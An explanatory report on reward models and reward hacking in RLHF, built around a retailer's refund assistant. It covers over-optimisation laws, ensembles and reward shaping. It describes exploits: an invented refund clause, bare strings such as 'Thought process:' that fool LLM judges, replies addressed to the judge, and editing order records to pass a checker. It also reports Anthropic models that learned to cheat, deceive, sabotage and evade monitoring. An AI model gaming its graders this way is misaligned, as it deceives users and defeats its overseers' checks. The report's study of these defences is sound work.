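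In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where the policy wrote new stories throughout training, the more accurate judge often trained the worse policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs than judges that answered immediately, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the less accurate judge reached a higher peak rating, and five of those gaps were clearly larger than chance. The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The researchers also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

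*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though they affect training differently. Grader B in the earlier example wrongly ranks a refusal above a premature promise, but it scores both below its average of 0.45. The update therefore makes both less likely, and the mistake is harmless. Some mistakes even help. If the policy often produces a mediocre reply and rarely an excellent one, scoring the mediocre reply accurately can keep the policy producing it for a long time, while scoring it too low can move the policy towards the excellent one.

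Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a mistake when every wrongly favoured response scores below the policy's average. They trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation with those results above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The conclusions were similar when the accuracy figures came from *RewardBench 2*.

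Two other benchmarks from 2026 report better predictions. *R-Align* (2026) checks whether a generative reward model reaches the right verdict for the right reasons. On one set of human preferences, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. The reward models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow an individual's preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Following a company's house style is a similar problem, so this is probably the more relevant design for the retailer to copy.

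Most of these experiments used another model in place of human judgement. Razin's and Shang's teams both treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as ground truth, but it matched people on only 61% of the harder prompts in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. The reference model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* was trained on votes on Reddit stories. This is a fair way to study how one grader's errors affect training towards another grader's standard, but it provides weaker evidence of how much people would like the resulting policies.

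On this evidence, accuracy is useful for rejecting reward models that score low, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two decent ones that differ by only a few points.

### A trial run

The retailer can settle that choice by trying the reward models on a small scale and asking its managers to judge the results. Best-of-n selection takes the least work because it needs no training. The policy writes 16 replies to each of 200 new questions, and the reward model picks one reply per question. A manager then compares that reply with one picked at random, with the two shown in random order and without labels. If the managers don't prefer the reward model's picks, there is no point in training against it.

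About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a true preference rate of 60% four times out of five. At three minutes each, they take ten hours, which costs $600 at the hourly rate of $60 assumed earlier. Detecting a rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons. Smaller tests are often inconclusive. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes a follow-up in which a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. It chose the story from the non-reasoning side 42 times, which is compatible with a true rate from 42% to 63%.

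Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can't detect low variance in them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, so Grader A would get the best possible result on this test despite its tiny variance. A short training run can expose the problem. The retailer could train its policy on 500 prompts instead of 10,000, once with each candidate reward model and with all other settings the same, and have managers compare the resulting replies blind. With 16 replies to each prompt and five passes, each run needs 40,000 scores, a twentieth of the full number.

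*PoEM* (2026) proposes a way to preview the result of a new reward without any further training. It takes policies that a developer has already trained on other rewards, all from the same starting model, and weights and combines them to approximate the policy that the new reward would produce. A company that has tuned several assistants from the same base model could use the method to decide which reward models are worth training against, but a company on its first project would have no policies to combine.

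The managers should judge replies from several points in the trial, since a reward model's early lead may not last. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, some learned reward models improved the policy faster at first than the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from these models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and in some cases the policy began to worsen.

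## How training exploits a reward model's errors

A reward model can do well on every check and still lead a policy astray, because training changes the replies that it has to score. The argument that this tends to happen has three premises:

1. A reward model learns from a limited sample of verdicts, so some of its scores are wrong.
2. The errors differ from one response to another.
3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.

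Training favours responses whose scores are too high. A reply can score 0.9 because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the update treats both cases alike. Similarly, a shop that hires the best interviewee out of 50 applicants has probably picked someone who was lucky as well as able.

The first premise holds for every reward model, because nobody can label every reply a policy might write. The second usually holds, but it fails if the reward model overrates every reply to a prompt by the same amount, because group-relative advantages cancel out that error. The third holds only for replies the policy produces during training.

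Even if all three premises are true, the replies need not get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the variance is 0.04 for quality and 0.01 for noise, four-fifths of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality. The score increasingly overstates the replies' quality, but they keep improving. They get worse only if the overrated replies are worse than the ones they replace.

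### How a rare reply becomes common

The objective's exact solution shows how this can happen. For a reward r and a KL price β, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". A low probability under the reference model holds a response back, but a high score can make up for it, and more easily as β falls.

Suppose the reference model gives the customer with the kettle one of three replies. Most often it asks for a photograph without saying where to send it, which the reward model scores at 0.5. One time in ten it also links to the upload page, which scores 0.8. One time in a thousand it politely refuses and cites a clause that does not exist. None of the managers' 5,000 verdicts covered an invented clause, but replies that cited the policy usually won, so the reward model scores this one at 1.1. The managers would agree with the first two scores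 but give the third reply zero.

| β | Asks for a photograph only | Links to the upload page | Invents a clause | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 86.8% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 65.8% | 32.8% | 1.5% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 27.2% | 60.7% | 12.2% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 19.8% | 79.8% | 1.04 | 0.16 |

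The invented clause scores 0.3 higher than the link but starts out 100 times rarer. When β is 0.1, the higher score multiplies the clause's odds relative to the link by about 20, so the link remains more common. When β is 0.05, it multiplies them by about 400, which makes the clause about four times as common as the link.

At β = 0.1, one customer in eight now gets a false refusal, but average quality is still rising because the gains from helpful replies outweigh the losses from false refusals. A company that watches only the average would therefore miss the problem until it was well established.

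The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real training can reinforce an invented clause only if the policy samples one. With 10,000 prompts like this one and 16 replies to each, the starting policy would produce about 160 examples in one pass. Each would have a strong effect, because a reply that scores higher than 15 others that tie has a group-relative advantage of 3.87, however small its lead. If the reference model invented a clause only once in a billion replies, the training run would probably never sample one, and the reward model's error would do no harm.

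### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true reward. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

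The researchers fitted a curve for each of two methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in true reward. For best-of-n selection,

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(a − b log d)

For both methods, a larger a means a steeper climb and a larger b means an earlier fall, but the values of a and b differ between the methods.

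The best-of-n curve has a slope of a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/2b. The gain is a²/4b at the peak and falls back to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of d² = 6.25. Because best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

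d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b times d. This peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20 and the gain is 1.8. Reducing b to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 41 and raises the gain to 2.2. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

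A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier, though they suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

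They attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any that people compared. Random noise cannot explain the fall, because with only the kind of noise described earlier, the true reward would never drop.

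The experiment leaves out labelling errors, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas a manager can click on a reply that only looks right. The models are also old. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, such as DPO, when GPT-4 judges quality. A company that chooses DPO to avoid training a separate reward model therefore still faces over-optimisation.

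### More labels and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response would be a candidate answer to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms inside the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Beyond a certain point, a larger KL allowance cannot help without more comparisons.

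The limit rises very slowly with M. If p is 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 4.6 for the retailer's 5,000 comparisons and 6.9 for 50,000. Ten times as many labels would raise the maximum gain by only 22%. The 4.6 figure does not give the retailer a safe KL limit for its own run, because much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not affect quality.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that each reward model could achieve closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal policy, but no actual reinforcement-learning run.

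How far training exploits a reward model's errors also depends on which replies the labels cover. In iterated training, a company collects new verdicts on the current policy's replies, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model to label preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. After the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL, but some over-optimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

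The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from its supervised version. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. This was partly because their responses had become less varied, so the next round had fewer distinct responses to compare. If the retailer's assistant has learned to invent clauses, correcting the reward model may not be enough to stop it.

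### Errors among the best replies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring responses, because the exponential in the best policy's formula gives those responses most of the weight.

Their formula shows that two reward models with the same accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. One imaginary reward model ranks the best half of the responses correctly and the worst half in reverse, while another ranks the worst half correctly and the best half in reverse. Both rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and both move the policy the same KL distance from the reference model, about 1.3. The policy trained with the first beats the reference model 90% of the time, almost as often as with a perfect reward model, but the policy trained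 with the second wins only 60% of the time.

This helps explain why accuracy on held-out pairs predicts training results so poorly. It is also a problem for companies, because the best replies are rare in the data and hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and a smaller model apply them, then compared the scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The scores agreed with those preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, which is below half because ties counted as mistakes. When the team trained policies on health and finance questions with these rubrics, win rates peaked early and then fell quickly. Written criteria therefore do not prevent over-optimisation, although rubrics refined by comparing excellent responses delayed it.

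The theorem generously assumes that the score is a function of true quality, so two equally good replies always get the same score. A reward model that is biased toward long replies breaks this assumption whenever it scores the longer of two equally good replies higher. The theorem also assumes that the scores have the same overall distribution as true quality, which rules out a bad reply with a score far above any that a good reply could get.

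### Heavy-tailed errors

Such extreme scores can make the KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Household wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, since a random sample occasionally includes a billionaire, but adult height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves exactly like the reference model almost all the time, but on rare occasions it produces a response with an enormous score.

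In the following example, the policy raises its average score by about 10 points by producing high-scoring responses more often. The reference model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

| Score of the extreme response | Share of the policy's responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
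| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the extreme responses are so improbable under the reference model that producing them takes about 10 units of KL divergence in every row. With a heavy tail, the required divergence falls almost to zero. In the last row, the average score rises by 10 with negligible KL divergence, but the service has not improved, because 9,999 out of 10,000 customers get the same replies as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

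If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality keeps rising as β falls, without limit if quality has no upper limit. This result is only weakly reassuring because real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for samples from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be over 13, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Both reward models are now old. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, and training might never reach it.

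A grader with a maximum score, such as a retailer's judge that scores replies from 0 to 1, cannot have this problem, although ordinary over-optimisation can still occur without extreme scores, as the invented clause shows. Group-relative training also limits the damage. In a group of 16 replies, no advantage can exceed 3.87, so a score of 100,000 has no more effect than a narrow win. But such a score makes the other 15 advantages nearly equal, so the policy learns almost nothing from the differences between those replies. The risk to the retailer is greatest if it rewards replies by how much each customer later spends, because a few customers will spend far more than the rest.

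### Four problems with different causes

Four problems can make the refund assistant's score misleading, and they need different remedies. People often call any problem with a reward "reward hacking."

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but makes the replies worse. For example, a retailer's managers might prefer replies from step 300 of a training run to those from step 600, even though the score rose throughout. Several small changes can cause this together. The replies may have become slightly longer, vaguer and more apologetic, with the reward model scoring each change a little too highly.

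*Reward hacking* is a specific behaviour the policy learns that exploits a flaw in the reward model, such as citing an invented clause. A policy can hack its reward before it over-optimises. At β = 0.1, for example, false refusals were spreading while the average reply was still improving.

With a *wrongly specified objective*, the developer has chosen the wrong thing to measure, so even an accurate grader can reward bad replies. If the retailer rewards closed tickets, a reward model that predicts closures perfectly will favour the reply that makes customers give up. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this mistake ontological, because the developer uses the wrong measure for the right idea. A developer can also give the right measures the wrong weights, or apply them to too narrow a range of cases. Collecting more of the same labels corrects none of these mistakes. The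 retailer can tell that the objective is at fault if a perfect predictor of its labels would still reward the bad reply.

*Tampering with a checker* means changing the grader, or the records it relies on, instead of improving the answer. Suppose the assistant can edit order records, and a program compares the purchase date in its reply with the date in the record. The assistant gives the wrong date and then changes the record to match. The program, which does not use the reward model, applies its rule correctly and accepts the wrong date.

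The term "reward hacking" can mislead. In *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to screen résumés using a hand-written reward. Harsh penalties in early versions made the model too negative about candidates, and milder ones helped. They call this reward hacking, but the model seems to have responded reasonably to penalties that its developers had set too high, which would make the problem a wrongly specified objective. The study used synthetic résumés and only 104 test cases, so it is useful mainly as an illustration.

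A reply that contains text addressed to the judge, such as a claim that it meets every criterion, is harder to classify. It is reward hacking, although it resembles tampering, because the policy changes only its own reply, which the judge is supposed to read. The flaw is that the judge follows the text. Scale's contract model is also a case of reward hacking, since the judge treated the model's extra line as part of its own instructions.

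### Documented exploits

Length is a commonly reported exploit. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because the policy exploited other weaknesses.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured several such weaknesses separately by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. It compared the choices of four trained reward models and three prompted judges with those of people, using 100 pairs of answers for each feature and three people for each pair. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across all features, they disagreed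 with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

A reward model's strong preference can match people's own. The reward models favored lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. With flattery, the prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The trained reward models chose it no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs because they chose it in different ones.

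The training data contained much weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in their data into a much stronger preference. Training can then amplify that preference again in the policy, as it did with the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from users' heart reactions and the flattery that GPT-4o learned partly from thumbs-up ratings.

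Some exploits contain no answer at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to decide whether the policy's answer to each question matched a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, but the judge kept marking them correct.

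The team then tried ten such strings, including a single space and a single colon, on a range of judges and trained graders. The table shows how often each judge or grader accepted the strings as correct answers to a set of general questions.

| Grader | Average over ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge, trained to grade | 19.6% | 54.1% |
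| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained to grade | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The results varied with the questions. On another set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time, and on some questions GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and asking a judge to reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings, after which it accepted almost none of the strings. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well resist these particular strings.

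An exploit that works only occasionally can still come to dominate the policy's outputs. If the policy answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time and the judge accepts a lone colon as a correct answer 10% of the time, the colon yields five times as much reward on average as a real attempt. The judge therefore needs to be hardest to fool on the questions the policy answers correctly least often. Empty openings are also easy for a policy to discover, because many real answers begin with one and the policy only has to stop there.

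### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the harm from exploiting a reward can spread beyond the task on which the policy trained. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that the model cooperated with malicious actors and undermined safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

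Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Claude Opus, which the company trained on 80 programming and other production environments it knew could be cheated. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It behaved well in tests without a clear grader, which suggests that it had learned to pursue reward rather than become generally malicious.

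The 2025 result came from coding tasks, where a program typically runs tests on the model's work. It is not evidence that a reward model that teaches a refund assistant to pad its replies will also lead it to sabotage its employer. Cheating on a test is a deliberate way around the task, and the researchers had told the model how to do it, whereas a policy that slowly drifts towards longer replies may never represent this as cheating. The Decoder reported that strict instructions against hacking made the wider misbehaviour more likely, which also suggests that the model's understanding of what it is doing matters.

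An exploit that involves deception or tampering is a more plausible danger to the model's other behaviour. An assistant that learns to invent policy clauses practises deceiving customers, and one that edits order records to satisfy a checker is doing something very close to cheating on a coding test. Whether such habits spread beyond customer service is an open question, but the retailer has more reason to worry about them than about overlong answers.

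Stronger models may also exploit graders more deliberately. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. OpenAI now reports on its alignment blog that several frontier models, at some points in their training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A policy that does this can work out that the grader rewards citations and try one, rather than having to produce an invented clause by chance once in a thousand replies.

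## Limiting and detecting reward hacking

The invented clause became common in the earlier example because the reward model overrated it, the policy occasionally produced it, and training continued long enough to reinforce it. A developer can address any of these causes by keeping the policy close to its starting version, reducing the reward model's errors, or using a program to reject replies regardless of their score. Each defence misses some errors, so a company also needs a way to detect when they fail.

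### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty protects against the reward model's errors on replies unlike those in its training data. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the penalty's coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 when training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. The reward model's score fell, but a judge preferred the policy's replies more often.

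Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the KL penalty does not correct the reward model. It penalises good and bad changes equally, so a penalty large enough to prevent over-optimisation can also prevent improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using small reward models trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Preventing over-optimisation required a penalty weight (β) of 0.2, at which the policy performed significantly worse.

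A small β is risky too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the damage from a reward model's errors grows exponentially as β shrinks. It also finds that PPO, GRPO and DPO earned much less reward than was theoretically possible at the same KL divergence. The divergence is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a run has optimized against its reward model.

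Early stopping limits the same drift by ending the run, and it needs no frozen reference model. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training reward usually keeps rising after the replies have begun to get worse.

Thomson Reuters left out the KL penalty when it trained Thomson by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues kept only clipping, which removes the incentive to change a reply's probability by more than a set amount in one update. Clipping compares the new probability with that under the recent version of the policy that wrote the reply, so it doesn't limit the total drift. If each update made every token of a rare 200-token reply 0.1% more likely, the reply would become 22% more likely after one update and nearly 500 million times as likely after 100.

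Leaving out the penalty is reasonable when a program calculates most of the reward, as in the earlier mathematics example. Thomson is an intermediate case. Most of its rewards come from judges, but the judges' scores are capped, several judges use source documents, and experts compared the finished model with its rivals. The retailer should keep the penalty for at least its first run, because its reward model was trained on 5,000 verdicts and it has not yet seen how that model fails.

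### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. It helps with errors that differ between reward models, such as those caused by random starting weights or the order of the training data. Suppose the retailer trains three reward models on the same verdicts with different random seeds, and they score three replies about the kettle:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
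|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the money at once | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Links to the upload page | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Invents a clause | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Two of the three reward models overrate the premature promise, so it narrowly beats the helpful reply when the three scores are averaged. If the minimum score is used instead, one accurate reward model is enough to reject it. Subtracting half the variance from the mean, which penalises disagreement, also puts the helpful reply ahead. But all three reward models were trained on the same verdicts, and all three overrate the invented clause. Their scores for it hardly differ, so it wins under every rule.

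Coste and colleagues tested these rules on ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the variance penalty both avoided over-optimisation even with a quarter of the labels wrong, while the mean did not. With PPO, both still needed a KL penalty, but a β of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed. This penalty caused no notable loss of performance.

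Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs but gave different scores to replies from policies trained against them, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. In a best-of-n test, summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

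Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. A chat assistant trained against one of them wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all err in the same direction on replies far from their training data, and training pushes the policy toward such replies.

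Adding more members will not fix this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result of training against its average approaches the result of training against what its members' scores have in common, including any shared bias. Going from five members to 20 roughly halves the effect of their independent errors and leaves the bias unchanged. The retailer can't pretrain its own language models, but it can build its reward models on open models from different developers, which probably differ more than models that vary only in their random seed. The reward models would still share any errors that come from mistakes in the managers' verdicts.

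The choice of rule matters less than the choice of members. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually the best or close to it and the minimum generally worse. The minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores for a prompt, so one member could score every reply lower than the others do and supply the minimum each time. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

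Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula:

−c log( average of e^(−score/c) )

A very large c gives the mean, and a c close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. The scores for the premature promise are not normally distributed, so the variance version is inaccurate for them. With c at 0.1, the full formula gives 0.31, but the variance version gives 0.12, which is lower than any of the three scores. The variance is also hard to estimate with few members. With five, the typical error is about 71%, so the retailer should give the variance only a small weight.

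Newer methods estimate uncertainty without running several large models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to estimate the uncertainty of each score, then gives uncertain responses less weight in GRPO. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses best-of-n selection and subtracts from each response's score an uncertainty estimate designed to be high for unusual responses. This may work better against flaws that reward models share, since an invented clause can look unusual even when every reward model scores it highly. However, it may also lower the score of an unusually good response.

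### Bounding and reshaping the reward

Very high scores are often the least trustworthy, so another defence reduces what the policy can gain from them. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score r with

σ(r − r₀)

where r₀ is the score of a reply that the reference model wrote to the same prompt. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, this is the estimated probability that a manager would prefer the new reply to the old one. Raising the gap from 0 to 2 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01.

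Fu and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter model with PPO under several defences. After one pass through the data, a judge compared each policy with the starting model, with a correction for length:

| Defence | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Cutting off scores more than one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
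| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping extreme reward scores failed, perhaps because the clipping limits rose with the running average of the scores. The policy trained without defenses was also a weak baseline, because its KL penalty coefficient (β) was only 0.005 and a larger penalty had already helped in a separate test.

PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). Its main advantage was that quality stayed high for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less. The training reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gave a practical signal to stop. People checked the judge only on a small scale, with two of the researchers comparing 200 pairs of replies from another PAR run. They preferred the policy's replies 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%.

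The retailer would benefit less because it uses GRPO. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO, and they think much of PAR's benefit comes from steadying an extra network, which PPO uses to estimate its baseline and GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which undoes some of the shaping. If four replies beat the reference reply by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, their shaped rewards all lie between 0.993 and 1. The division magnifies the small differences between them, so the top reply's advantage falls only from 1.34 to 0.91. A company that wants the reward to level off should consider leaving out the division.

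### Training on known exploits

After finding an exploit, the retailer can train the reward model to reject it. The retailer could take 300 good replies, insert an invented clause into a copy of each, and add the pairs to the training data with the original marked as better. Managers don't need to label the pairs, because the retailer already knows which reply in each pair it altered. This approach worked well on the judge that had accepted empty openings.

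The new data should include pairs in which a reply that cites a real clause beats one that cites nothing, or the reward model may learn to penalise all citations. Even with these pairs, the repair covers only exploits that somebody has found, and the next policy will move towards whatever the repaired reward model overrates.

*IR³* (2026) instead fine-tunes the policy. It separates the estimated reward into features that reflect good answers and features that reflect hacking, then trains the policy with the hacking part removed or subtracted. Another version sets a ceiling on hacking and automatically increases the penalty whenever the average exceeds it. The retailer could set a ceiling of 1% on replies with unsupported refund rules, so it would not have to guess the right penalty in advance. All of these versions depend on identifying the hacking features correctly.

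### Fresh labels from the current policy

In each round of iterated training, managers give new verdicts on the current policy's replies. This deals with exploits that nobody predicted, because the managers see whatever the policy has started to do.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the true reward rises by a further

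b · d · log k

With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single stage that stops at the peak gains 1.8. A second stage adds 1.2, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add, which may not hold in real training. It also predicts no improvement in errors already reflected in the value of a, such as ordinary noise in the scores.

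These diminishing returns match the slowdown that Wolf and colleagues saw after the third round. Their worst results came when they kept the reward model's dataset the same size, sampled equally from every round, and continued training from the previous policy. The retailer should keep all its old verdicts and plan for two refreshes after the first round. If each refresh needs 1,000 verdicts, it will take managers 50 hours and cost $3,000.

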